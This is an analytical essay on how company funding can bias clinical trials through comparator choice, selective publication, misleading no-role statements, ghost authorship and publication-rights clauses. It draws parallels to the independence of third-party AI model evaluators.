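Suppose a company wants to show that its new painkiller works. It could compare the drug with a placebo even though a good painkiller already exists, or with a low dose of the existing painkiller. It could measure pain after one hour because its own drug acts quickly. It could combine several outcomes into one score, so that a large effect on something minor hides the lack of effect on something patients care about. In each case, the randomisation and blinding could be perfect, and the result could be accurate for the comparison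 and outcome the company chose.

Companies appear to make several of these choices more often than other funders do. Among the trials that Hughes and colleagues reviewed, 45.5 percent of the company-funded ones used a placebo, compared with 23.5 percent of the others. Company-funded trials also used surrogate outcomes more often (48.5 against 35.9 percent), measuring something like a laboratory result in place of illness or death. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy*, a review of 25 trials of one epilepsy drug, also found a strong association between funding source and the choice of comparison treatment.

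A funder can also design a trial in which a product is likely to fail. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) describes an independent analysis from 1996, which found that the herbal remedy St John's wort helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran its own trial and reported that the remedy did not work for major depression. Critics objected that Pfizer's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's keenest advocates did not expect it to help them. An AI developer that wanted a reassuring result could similarly have evaluators test a model on tasks that are too hard for it, when success at easier tasks would already be dangerous.

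Some of these choices have ordinary explanations. Bastian, in *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias*, gives the example of tafamidis, a drug for a rare heart condition that costs over $250,000 a year in the United States. Its manufacturers have not been providing it for trials of possible competitors, and researchers at Germany's health technology agency estimate that buying it would add €40 million a year to the cost of a medium-sized trial. A rival company that tests its drug against a placebo, in a country where tafamidis isn't available, may just be avoiding that cost, but doctors still don't find out which drug is better.

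Companies also have little reason to fund research on some questions. *Federal and Industry Sponsorship in US Cancer Clinical Trials* (Unger, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared cancer trials sponsored by the US government with those sponsored by companies. According to Clinical Trials Arena, the government's trials were more likely to test whether patients could take a treatment at a lower dose, less often or for less time without doing worse. A manufacturer would sell less of its drug if they could.

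Selective reporting can distort the evidence even when a trial is fair. Company-funded trials of the influenza drug Tamiflu at first indicated that it reduced hospital admissions and serious complications, and governments stockpiled it. A later Cochrane review found that 60 percent of the patient data from the large placebo-controlled treatment trials had never been published, and that the drug was less effective against complications than the published results had suggested. A risk-of-bias check on the published trials could not have revealed this, because reviewers can't assess a trial they don't know about.

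### What the most-cited trials can and cannot show

Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined the 600 most cited clinical trials from 2019 to 2022 in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Companies had fully or partly funded 409 of the trials, and 364 of those (89 percent) reached a conclusion that favoured a company-sponsored treatment.

That figure can't prove bias, because nobody knows what it would have been without bias. Most products that reach a large trial have already passed smaller ones. Trials that change medical practice also attract citations, so successful trials are more likely to be among the most cited. The definition of "favourable" was fairly generous. It included treatments that proved no worse than a rival, if the trial was designed to show that, and treatments that benefited only a subgroup of patients. Siena and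 colleagues write that their results "do not necessarily prove industry bias".

Comparisons within the 409 trials are more informative. Results favoured the sponsor in 86 percent of randomised trials and 98 percent of the others (90 of 92). Most of the non-randomised trials had no comparison group, which makes an unfavourable result less likely. Results also favoured the sponsor more often when companies were the only funders (92 percent) than when they shared the cost (80 percent), though a company may be more willing to fund a trial alone when it is confident in the product.

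### The same drugs under different funders

Trials of the same two drugs with different sponsors can help separate the effect of funding from the quality of the drugs. Oostrom found many such trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three with other funding.

The main analysis covers 509 published randomised, double-blind trials. For each pair of drugs, it compares a drug's results in trials that involved its maker with its results in trials that did not. Involvement is defined broadly and includes having an author who worked for the company or declared a financial tie to it. Paroxetine, another antidepressant, is an example of this comparison. In trials involving its maker, 47 percent of patients on paroxetine responded, against 31 percent on placebo, an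 advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without its maker's involvement, the figures were 25 and 23 percent, an advantage of 2 points. The maker's involvement was therefore associated with a 14-point larger advantage over placebo.

Across all the pairs, the maker's involvement raised a drug's reported advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. The effect was larger, at 83 percent, when Oostrom compared company-funded trials only with each other, where rival companies can have opposite interests. Most of the evidence comes from antidepressants, and the result for antipsychotics alone was not statistically significant.

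Companies tested more effective drugs than other funders did, which innocently explains part of their better results. But they also tested those drugs against weaker competitors. Oostrom's method removes both effects by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against the same competitors, and a substantial gap remains between the results of company-funded trials and others.

Observable features of the trials, such as dose, length and the severity of patients' illness, explained only about 4 percent of that gap, though this estimate is very uncertain and could not cover factors such as how closely doctors monitored their patients. Publication explained much more, because trials that favoured a sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, while results mattered less for publication when the drug's maker was not involved. Oostrom estimated that if all the unpublished trials were visible,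 the gap would shrink by about half under one set of assumptions and by about 90 percent under another. These estimates are rough because Oostrom treated the unpublished trials that researchers found as typical of those they didn't.

The gap also narrowed after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial, but other rules and habits were changing in the same years, so it may not explain all of the narrowing.

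If publication is the main problem, a funder can bias the evidence without changing how any trial is run. A clause that protected the evaluator's methods but left the developer with an approval right, like the one in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, would not prevent most of the effect that Oostrom measured.

### Should funding alone lower a study's rating?

Some methodologists think company funding should not by itself count against a trial. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024), in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, point out that companies can afford to supervise every hospital in a trial closely and expect regulators to examine the results. The statistician Jonathan Sterne made a similar case to a Cochrane meeting in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013), noting that highly skilled and experienced professionals tend to run company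 trials. The evidence on blinding supports this view, as does the finding by Hughes and colleagues that 78 percent of company-funded trials posted their results on the US government's trial registry, compared with 41 percent of others. However, the median company trial had fewer patients than the median for other trials (557 compared with 648).

Lima and colleagues call vested financial and intellectual interests the largest threat to the trustworthiness of company-funded studies. They want readers to look for specific faults, such as a weak comparison treatment, a misleading combined outcome, conclusions that go beyond the results, or missing trials. When a reader can see the fault, this is better advice than discounting every company-funded study, but it is harder to follow when the fault is a trial that nobody published.

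Several smaller studies also found no clear gap. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of hand surgery, found that the main outcome was positive in 46.9 percent of company-funded trials and 37.3 percent of unfunded ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found almost no association between company funding and the size of effects in cardiovascular trials, but only 12 percent of its trials lacked such funding. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found positive results in 85 percent of company-funded trials and 67 percent of those that declared no company funding. This gap was no longer significant when the researchers looked separately at trials with an active comparison treatment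 and trials with a placebo or no comparison treatment. That would fit the idea that the choice of comparison matters, but only 37 trials declared no company funding, too few to support firm conclusions.

Roig-Loscertales (2025), in *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?*, makes the most thorough objection to calling funding a bias. Cochrane defines bias as a systematic error, meaning that repeated runs of a study would be wrong on average. On his reading, funding counts as a bias only if there is a specific mechanism, evidence that it produces such errors, and no other explanation. He argues that choosing a placebo or a convenient outcome is legitimate, and that a public funder running the same trial would probably get the same result. Regulators and ethics committees also have to approve trials, so companies cannot design them however they like.

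His test case is ranibizumab, a drug for an eye disease that destroys central vision. In two company-sponsored trials, patients gained an average of 7.2 and 11.3 letters on an eye chart. In a later trial funded by the US National Eye Institute, patients who matched those in the earlier trials gained 9.8 and 10.8 letters, so the company's figures were evidently not inflated.

One drug can't settle the general question, and the reason for the public trial somewhat supports the view that company funding favours the company. Doctors were already using a similar drug, bevacizumab, which cost about $50 an injection when ranibizumab cost $1,950. They wanted to know whether the cheaper drug worked as well, and it took a public funder to run a large trial comparing the two. The company-sponsored trials were accurate about whether ranibizumab worked, but they didn't show whether bevacizumab worked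 as well.

Oostrom's study comes closer to the test that Roig-Loscertales wants, because it compares trials of the same pair of drugs with different funders. Its results also suggest how both sides could be partly right. If selective publication explains most of the gap, many individual company-funded trials may have no systematic error in Cochrane's sense, while the published trials taken together still exaggerate how well the drugs work. Whether that counts as "funding bias" is mostly a matter of definition, but it would mislead a doctor who relied on the published trials.

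Estimates of how often company-funded trials come out favourably don't show how far any one trial exaggerates, so using them to correct a trial's result could make the correction much too large or too small. Roig-Loscertales describes a proposal by the philosopher Miriam Solomon to divide a company-funded trial's result by 2.05, an estimate of this kind expressed as a ratio of odds. A drug that appeared to make pain relief three times as likely would then count as making it only 1.46 times as likely.

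Cochrane is trying a less mechanical approach, the *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*, in which reviewers judge whether a trial's funders or researchers give cause for "notable concern" and how good the information behind that judgement is. Cochrane has circulated an unpublished version and taught reviewers to use it in a February 2026 webinar. The AI Evaluator Forum's checklist covers some of the same issues, but evaluators fill it in about themselves, whereas TACIT is for people who had no part in the trial.

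Researchers know much less about which kinds of support bias trials. Bastian notes that the Cochrane review doesn't define sponsorship precisely or distinguish support by amount or type. A 2022 review that she considers the best available found no study that adequately measured whether the amount of money matters. It found only one study of companies that just supplied the drug for a trial, and that small study showed no effect. The nearest equivalent in AI to supplying the drug is giving free model access to an evaluator like METR, which refuses developers' money. The medical evidence is too limited to show whether this access biases METR's findings.

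## Does a no-role statement match what happened?

Medical papers often describe a company's role in a trial incompletely, and sometimes wrongly. Researchers have checked these descriptions by asking the trials' authors what happened and by comparing papers with protocols, the detailed plans that ethics committees approve before a trial starts. Both methods revealed company involvement that readers could not have learned about from the papers. False statements seem to be rarer than omissions and statements that are true only on a narrow reading.

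### What the lead authors reported

*Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 trials of drugs, vaccines and medical devices that companies had fully funded. The trials were published in leading general medical journals between 2014 and 2017, and each had at least one author from a university, hospital, clinic or non-profit research centre. The researchers noted how each paper described the company's role, then surveyed the lead academic authors about what had happened.

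According to the papers, academics ran only 8 of the 200 trials without the funder or a contract research organisation, a firm that companies hire to carry out parts of a trial. In four of those eight, the lead academic author had disclosed other conflicts of interest involving the funder. Funders helped to design 183 of the trials, report 173 and analyse the data from 146. Academic authors helped to analyse the data from only 79. Most papers on these company-funded trials therefore disclosed that the company was involved.

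In ten papers, the authors stated that the funder had no role in the data analysis but left it unclear who did the analysis. A contract research organisation paid by the funder could have done it, and the statement would still have been true.

Eighty of the 200 lead authors answered at least some of the survey. Ten said that an employee of the funder or a contractor had worked on the analysis or the writing without being named in the paper. Another seven described involvement in the design, analysis or reporting that the paper left out. That makes 17 of 80, or about one in five. One respondent, the last author on the paper, did not know who had written the first draft. Rasmussen and colleagues think 17 is probably too low, because some lead authors had only a small part in their trials and may not have known who else was involved.

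Not all of the 17 cases are false no-role statements. Some of the papers disclosed one kind of company involvement but omitted another, and some of the people left out worked for contractors. The response rate was also low, at 40 percent, even after seven reminder emails and follow-ups by letter and phone. Authors with something to hide may have chosen not to reply, or authors with a grievance may have been more likely to. The respondents' experiences may therefore not be typical, even though their trials had similar recorded characteristics to the others.

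Most respondents were satisfied. Sixty-seven were still working with the funder or would do so again, and only one would not. Three reported that the funder had delayed publication. Nine reported disagreements, mostly about design or reporting, and generally described them as minor. In one trial, the academics insisted for safety reasons on a placebo group that the company did not want, and the company gave way. This is decent evidence that many collaborations work well and that academics can win arguments.

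It is weaker evidence that the funder had little control. Only 29 of the 80 respondents reported that academics had the final say on the design. One said the company generally listened to the academics' advice but did not need their agreement to finalise the protocol. Academics who accept from the start that the company will decide have less reason to argue with it. They also benefit from the work, with several respondents listing a publication in a famous journal among the rewards. However, respondents with financial ties to the funder did not report noticeably different experiences from those without.

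### How co-authorship can restore a veto

Eight respondents volunteered that their contracts let the funder review and comment on the paper but not approve it, which appears to be the same right that many AI evaluators accept. But in six of the eight trials, the funder's employees also co-authored the paper.

*Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) quotes journal editors' guidelines that require every author to give "final approval of the version to be published". A co-author can therefore hold up a paper even if the contract gives her employer no such power.

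Suppose the academics write that a new drug is no better than its rival, and the company asks for a softer conclusion. Under the contract, the academics can ignore the request. But the company's statistician is also an author, and she may be reluctant to approve a sentence her employer has just objected to. If she refuses, the academics can't submit the paper with her name on it. They could remove her name, but if she did the analysis, that would conceal who did it. They may also need her help to answer the journal's questions about the data. The easiest solution is to negotiate the sentence. Nobody has breached the contract, because the statistician objected as an author, not as the funder.

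This is weaker than a contractual veto. The academics can refuse to give in to her, and many company scientists would put accuracy first. Eight comments in a survey are also too few to show how often co-authorship has this effect. But 52 respondents in the survey reported that academics alone had the final say on the published paper, and 40 of their trials had co-authors who worked for the funder. Company co-authors are still common. Of the 600 highly cited trials that Siena and colleagues studied, 59 percent had company authors and 47 percent had company analysts, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*.

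A correction in JAMA Network Open, *Clarification of Role of Funder Statement* (2021), shows how little "autonomy" can mean when the researchers work for the funder. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which promotes plant-based diets, funded a trial of a low-fat vegan diet. According to the corrected statement, three authors employed by the committee took part in every stage, including the decision to submit the paper, while the Yale Diabetes Center had no role in the study. The statement adds that the committee's research team "had full autonomy in all aspects of the study". The team may well have been free from its managers' interference, but readers would expect an autonomous team to be independent of the funder too.

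An AI evaluator that wrote a joint paper with a developer's staff would have the same problem. Even if the contract gave the developer no right to approve the paper, its employees could still withhold their own approval as coauthors.

### What the protocols allowed

Surveys depend on respondents' memory and candour. Trial protocols avoid both problems because trial teams write them before anyone knows the results, but they show what a company could do, not what it did.

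In *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) examined 44 Danish protocols from 1994 and 1995 for company-initiated clinical trials. In 22 of them, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 contained other constraints, such as a requirement to show the company the manuscript first. None of the resulting papers disclosed these constraints. Gornall (2009) reports in *Industry attack on academics* that the group used Danish records because it could not get access to UK protocols.

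Journals expected less disclosure in those years. Only one of the 44 papers included any conflict-of-interest statement, so the omissions probably reflected custom more than concealment. Still, companies' contractual power had not shrunk a decade later. According to the blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), 61 percent of the 2004 protocols that the group examined gave the company ownership of the data or approval of the manuscript, and another 32 percent had other constraints.

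*Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) came closer to testing no-role statements directly. The Lancet requires authors to submit their protocols, and it shared those for the company-funded trials it had published in 2008 and 2009. Twelve of these trials appeared to be independent of the companies that paid for them. But in eight of them, the protocol suggested some company influence, because the company seemed to have written the protocol, could stop the trial early, had imposed confidentiality, or had some say over the manuscript.

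In four of the twelve, the paper stated that the company was not involved in writing the report, although the protocol gave it a role. Two of these protocols let the company review the manuscript, one required its approval, and one involved it in the writing. Only the last directly contradicts the published statement, since a company can review or even veto a report without writing any of it. But a reader who saw "not involved in writing" would be unlikely to guess that the company could block the paper.

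The Lancet study also covered 69 trials in which the company openly took part in managing or analysing the data. In 11 of them, the protocol and the paper differed on who did the analysis. Four of those protocols assigned it to the company or its contractor alone, while the papers credited academics, either alone or with the company. Some of these papers may be right, because plans change during a trial. But a change of plan can't explain why five lead authors in the Rasmussen survey denied having the access to the full data that their papers reported.

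A much larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), examined 647 protocols for trials with some company involvement. Ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the trials between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned an agreement about publication, 393 gave the company a right to review the manuscript or to reject it. The researchers counted these two rights together because the wording was often too vague to separate them. This is a serious limitation, because a right to suppress a paper is much harder to defend than a right to comment on it.

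Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021, *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*) used freedom of information requests to get the protocols and any publication agreements for 42 trials that Danish committees approved in 2012 and 2013. The company could review publications in 30 of the trials and delay them in 21. In 13, the academics had to comply with the company's comments, so its right to comment was in effect a right of approval. Such constraints applied in 29 of the 32 trials where a company was the main sponsor, but in only 1 of the 10 where it just provided support. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples.

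### The missing statisticians

Authors sometimes leave out the people who did the work, as well as the terms of a contract. In their 2007 study, Gøtzsche and colleagues looked for "ghost authors" in the 44 Danish trials from the 1990s. They counted anyone who wrote the protocol, did the statistical analysis or wrote the paper but wasn't named in it as an author, a member of the study group or a helper. They found evidence of ghost authors in 33 trials (75 percent), and in 31 of these the missing people were statisticians. Five protocols named their writers, all company employees. None of these employees were named in the published papers, although one had been promised authorship in the protocol.

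This rate is far above the 17 of 80 in the Rasmussen survey, partly because the Danish researchers could compare protocols with papers. They could find trials where the protocol assigned the analysis to the company but the paper mentioned no company statistician. The survey could count only what lead authors knew and chose to mention. Companies may also have become more open about their role without playing a smaller one. Papers listed company employees as authors in 64 percent of the Danish trials and 87 percent of the later ones.

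Leaving out a statistician's name matters more than most omissions because the analysis largely determines which conclusions the paper can support. Statisticians help decide which patients to exclude and how to handle missing data. Someone who analyses an AI evaluation makes similar decisions, such as whether to count a run as a failure if the model's tools crashed. A no-role statement is little use if the author who signs it doesn't know who made these decisions.

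### What medical schools accept in contracts

Universities could refuse to sign restrictive contracts. For *A national survey of provisions in clinical-trial agreements between medical schools* (2002), Schulman, Seils and colleagues interviewed officials at 108 of 122 US medical schools about their contracts for trials run at several hospitals. A few months earlier, an international committee of journal editors had issued stricter guidelines on authors' access to data and control over publication. At the median school, only 1 percent of contracts ensured that a paper's authors could see all of the trial's data.

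The median share of contracts that addressed editorial control of the paper was 40 percent, and the median share that guaranteed publication was under 1 percent, according to Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers' Independence*. Schools that coordinated a whole trial did better, with half of their contracts giving authors all the data. Schools that only participated usually received the data on their own patients, but one site almost never has enough patients to support a conclusion. A professor there might be free to publish but unable to check the company's analysis. Compliance was low partly because the guidelines were very new.

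Schools were firmer about outright control. Kasenda and colleagues describe a 2004 survey by Michelle Mello and colleagues, in which about 85 percent of 107 US medical schools said they would not let a company revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish results. The rest would allow it. These answers describe policy, not signed contracts, and they come from a different country than the Danish protocols, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A school could also refuse a veto, accept a right to comment and then let its professors write the paper with the company's employees.

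Even a small minority of schools that permit a veto weakens the others' position, because a company that wants one can take its trial there. AI developers can choose among evaluators in a similar way, and they have far fewer to persuade.

### How often papers describe the funder's role

Many papers on funded trials do not describe what the funder did. *Characteristics of funding of clinical trials* (2017) covers 200 trials published in 2015, of which 171 reported funding. All 171 named the funding source, but only half described the funder's role, and 1 percent gave the amount.

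Later studies suggest little improvement. In *Funder and authors' financial conflicts of interest information in trial publications*, Broager, Faltinsen and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 drug and device trials indexed in May 2022 and found that 58 percent of the papers did not report the funder's involvement. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Role of Funders and Authors*, Faltinsen, Todorovac and colleagues used an earlier sample, drawn from Cochrane reviews, and found that papers adequately described the role of funders with a conflict of interest in 20 of 36 cases. *Conflict of interest in the peer review process* reports a similar rate for funded randomised trials in general, 61 of 103. The samples and definitions differ too much to show a trend, but a large share of papers in each sample lacked the information.

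Some of these gaps are probably due to carelessness. Broager and colleagues filled them for 64 of 133 papers by checking trial registries, websites and similar sources, which took a median of 13 minutes per trial. They also found that 90 percent of papers adequately reported the authors' own financial ties, so authors evidently can make detailed disclosures when they are used to doing so. Protocols aren't a reliable substitute, since only 61 percent of those in one 2016 sample and 39 percent in another described the role of the sponsor and funder, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*.

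Naming the funder does not always reveal where the money came from, either. Among the funding statements from the 2015 trials, 54 named a not-for-profit organisation, and 26 of those left out support that the organisation had received from companies. A no-role statement about a charity can therefore be accurate without disclosing who funds the charity. Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about AI evaluators whose donors have interests in AI companies.

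### What a reader can infer

Kasenda and colleagues provide the best data on how far to trust a reassuring statement. They compared protocols with papers for 268 published trials whose publication agreements they could read.

| What the paper reported | Protocol gave the company a right to review or reject | Protocol left academics free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints on publication | 18 | 7 | 25 |
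| Company could review or reject | 45 | 1 | 46 |
| Nothing about an agreement | 177 | 20 | 197 |
| All papers | 240 | 28 | 268 |

Academics were free of constraints in 28 of the 268 trials, or about 10 percent. Among the 25 papers whose authors indicated that they were free, the share was 28 percent, nearly three times as high. The statement was therefore real evidence of freedom, but the academics were still more likely than not to be under some constraint. Among the papers that were silent on the matter, the share was 10 percent, the same as the overall rate, so silence was almost no evidence either way.

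Only six of the 268 trials had an unconstrained protocol, a paper that reported this correctly, and no company employee among the authors. In five of the six, academics rather than the company had formal responsibility for the trial.

These figures are rough because they rest on just 25 reassuring statements, about half of the papers date from 2007 or earlier, and some of the 18 apparent contradictions may involve only a right to comment. The researchers also did not ask whether any company had used its rights. If a company had a veto but never considered using it, a statement that it had no role would accurately describe what happened, though it would mislead readers about the contract.

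The value of a no-role statement also depends on its wording and on the funder. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for trial papers, gives a model statement from a trial supported by the charity Plan International, the Wellcome Trust and the United Nations AIDS programme. It rules out any role for the funders in the design, data collection, analysis, decision to publish or preparation of the manuscript. That is much stronger than "not involved in writing", because it could mislead only if one of those specific claims were wrong. It is also easier to believe when the funder has no product in the trial.

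Readers can check a no-role statement by looking at where the authors work. If the funder employs any of them, it had a role, whatever the contract allowed. Otherwise the statement deserves more trust, though the funder could still have supplied an unnamed statistician or held a right of approval.

Outsiders can't yet work out how often no-role statements about AI evaluations are accurate. Kasenda and colleagues could do so for trials because ethics committees had kept hundreds of protocols and let researchers read them. AI evaluators don't have to file their plans with any such committee, and under OpenAI's 2025 excerpts even the terms of the agreement are confidential. A no-role statement is some evidence that the evaluator worked freely, but readers have no track record to judge it by.

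## Do studies show less bias when the funder is kept out?

Nobody appears to have tested a non-interference clause directly. The closest evidence comes from clinical trials, where those at high risk of influence from a company funder exaggerate treatment effects by about 12 percent on average. This suggests that keeping the funder out could help, but those trials may differ from others in more than the funder's influence, and a study of cancer trials found no clear difference. The evidence is too limited to show whether a clause reduces bias, or by how much.

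### The missing experiment

An ideal experiment would randomize only the non-interference clause. A drug company would commission two trials of each of 100 treatments, with the same question and budget. A coin toss would decide which research team got a contract barring the company from the design, conduct, analysis and reporting, and which got the company's usual contract. If the treatments looked better under the usual contract, the difference in contracts would be the likely reason. The comparison would also have to include unpublished trials, since a company's right to approve publication might bias the evidence mainly by keeping unfavorable results unpublished.

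No company has an obvious reason to pay for this. An AI version would be cheaper because two evaluators can test the same model without recruiting hundreds of patients, but no developer seems to have tried it.

Oostrom compared antidepressant trials that tested the same pair of drugs but differed in who was involved. The comparison did not account for contract terms, so a company-funded trial with a strict non-interference clause counted the same as one without.

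### Comparing trials of the same treatment

A meta-analysis combines trials that asked roughly the same question, such as whether a certain drug prevents relapse. A meta-epidemiological study takes many meta-analyses and, within each one, compares the trials that have some feature with those that lack it. Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues write in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* that this markedly reduces the risk of confounding, where some other difference between the trials, such as how promising the drugs were, explains the result.

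These studies report a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of relapse are the number of patients who relapse divided by the number who don't. If 50 of every 100 untreated patients relapse, the odds are 1. Suppose a drug lowers the odds to 0.80 in trials free of company influence, so about 44 of every 100 treated patients relapse. In trials with company influence, the same drug appears to lower them to 0.70, or about 41 patients. Dividing 0.70 by 0.80 gives a ratio of about 0.88, and a ratio below 1 means that the company trials make the treatment look better. In this example, the drug appears to prevent almost 9 relapses per 100 patients instead of fewer than 6, so a ratio fairly close to 1 can still reflect a large exaggeration.

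*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight such studies, covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials.

| Studies pooled | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.06 |
| Those that examined company funding by itself | 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.17 |
| Those that examined the risk of influence by the funder | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.97 |

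Exaggerated effects were associated with a high risk of funder influence, but not with company funding alone. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and the difference between the two groups of studies was statistically significant (p = 0.02). If the influence caused the exaggeration, a clause that completely prevented that influence would remove an average exaggeration of about 12 percent (plausible range 3 to 21 percent). This comparison is probably the best evidence that keeping the funder out helps.

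This evidence is still fairly weak. The last two rows come from different studies, which may have covered different kinds of treatment, so the difference between the rows may have nothing to do with influence. The risk of influence is also a judgement about each trial, and a trial with a clause could be rated high risk or one without a clause low risk. Nejstgaard and colleagues note that their results differ from earlier theory and findings, and call for confirmation.

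A larger project called COMFIT (Commercial Funding in Trials) could provide better estimates. Its researchers got data from the teams behind 17 meta-epidemiological studies. Seven of those teams had never published an analysis of funding, which is useful because researchers may be less likely to publish such an analysis if it finds no effect. The COMFIT researchers removed overlaps and any meta-analysis in which all the trials had the same type of funding, which left 554 meta-analyses with 4,936 trials.

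In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues publish one preliminary estimate, a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for company funding. It is based on the largest of the 17 studies, which supplied about a fifth of the data, and they stress that it is not the main analysis. It also fits poorly with the 2023 review's ratio of 1.06 for funding alone. If company funding does exaggerate effects by 10 percent regardless of the company's role, the distinction between funding a study and influencing it may not hold.

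COMFIT has not reported any analysis by degree of funder influence. Its published breakdown divides the trials into those with non-commercial funding (28 percent), those with full or partial company funding (37 percent), and those that did not report who paid (35 percent). A trial that a company ran from start to finish is therefore in the same category as one that it only helped to fund.

### Cancer and psychiatric trials

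A few studies have sorted trials by what the company did. *Impact of industry collaboration on randomised controlled trials in oncology* (Linker, Yang and colleagues, 2017) examined 224 cancer trials published between May 2013 and December 2015 in journals that required authors to report the funder's role. In some trials, a company collaborated on the design, analysis or reporting. In others it only provided money, and the rest had no company funding.

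Trials in which the company collaborated were 1.11 times as likely to have positive results as trials without company funding (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.46). Trials that the company only paid for did not differ from those without company funding either. Linker and colleagues say their findings suggest that collaboration is not associated with a trial's outcome.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. If 50 of every 100 trials without company funding had positive results, the interval would put the figure for collaborative trials anywhere from about 43 to 73 of every 100. This range includes both no difference and the 64 that the Cochrane review's overall ratio for company funding would predict. The study therefore provides no evidence that keeping the company out reduces bias, but it would have needed a much narrower interval around a ratio of 1 to provide evidence that doing so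 makes no difference.

Linker and colleagues did find clear differences in method that favoured the companies. Collaborative trials were about three times as likely to blind patients, doctors and the people who assessed the results. They were also 1.32 times as likely to analyse patients in the groups to which they were originally assigned, which prevents dropouts from distorting the comparison. Collaborative trials used placebos 3.59 times as often, which probably explains part of the difference in blinding, because a placebo makes blinding easier. Still, excluding a company could mean losing some of its expertise. An AI evaluator that refused all technical help from a developer might similarly run a worse test.

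In psychiatry, the company's role seems to matter more. *Conflict of interest in psychiatry* (Ahmer, Arya and colleagues, 2005) reviewed five years of randomised drug trials in four journals. Results were positive in 91 percent of the trials that the manufacturer supported (125 of 138) and 78 percent of the others (39 of 50). Having a company employee among the authors "almost guaranteed" a positive result.

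A count of 190 psychiatric drug studies published in three leading journals from 2000 to 2004 separated company funding from authors' ties to drug companies. Results were positive in 74 of the 76 studies (97%) with an author who worked for, advised or held shares in a drug company. They were positive in 50 of the 70 studies (71%) with company funding but no such author, and in 28 of the 44 independent studies (64%). One would expect this pattern if company involvement caused the bias and money alone did not. However, the one person who rated the results knew who had funded each study, and the studies probably overlap with those that Ahmer and colleagues reviewed. Companies may also assign their own staff to the trials they expect to succeed.

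This is hard to study partly because company-funded trials without company involvement are rare. Siena and colleagues found that only 24 of the 303 highly cited trials funded solely by companies had no company author. Company analysts did all the analysis in 113 of the 303.

### Why funders stay out of some trials

Companies choose which trials to stay out of, and they may care less about those trials. Paludan-Müller and colleagues found that in Denmark, companies rarely restricted publication of trials they merely supported.

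Suppose a company runs the large trials that regulators will read before approving its drug, and also gives a professor money, with no conditions, to test the drug on a different disease. The drug has already passed smaller trials for the first disease, but it is unlikely to work for the second. The company's own trials will succeed more often even if it never interferes in any trial, so a researcher who compared the two kinds of trial might wrongly conclude that the professor's contract reduced bias.

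The error can also go the other way. A company that is confident of a good result risks little by agreeing not to interfere, so trials with a strict clause could have more favourable results than the rest, making the clause look useless even if it reduced bias.

Researchers who can insist on a clause may be the ones who need it least. METR's reputation probably helps it get good terms and also gives it a strong reason not to soften a finding. If METR's reports were harsher than those of a small evaluator that had given the developer an approval right, it would be hard to tell how much of the difference came from the contract. Comparing trials within a meta-analysis deals with the professor's long shot, since trials for different diseases would usually be in different meta-analyses, but it does less to control for confidence or reputation.

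### How wrong labels hide a difference

Studies like the one by Linker and colleagues depend on what papers disclose about the funder's role, and some of those disclosures are wrong. Lundh and colleagues checked protocols and found signs of company influence in 8 of 12 apparently independent trials.

Suppose that trials favour the product 80 percent of the time when the company is involved and 60 percent when it isn't. A researcher compares 90 trials correctly labelled as involving the company, 72 of which favour the product, with 90 labelled as independent. The table shows how the observed gap shrinks as more of the "independent" labels are wrong. The last column gives the number of trials needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

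| Wrong labels among the 90 "independent" trials | Favourable results among those 90 | Observed gap | Trials needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 (60%) | 20 points | About 80 |
| 30 | 60 (67%) | 13 points | About 170 |
| 60 | 66 (73%) | 7 points | About 630 |

In the last row, the 30 truly independent trials produce 18 favourable results and the 60 mislabelled ones produce 48. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by the share of "independent" labels that are correct. Here that is 20 points times one third, or about 7 points. Two thirds of the "independent" labels in that row are wrong, the same rate as in the 12 Lancet trials if every sign of influence was real. At that rate, a study of 224 trials would probably miss a true gap of 20 points.

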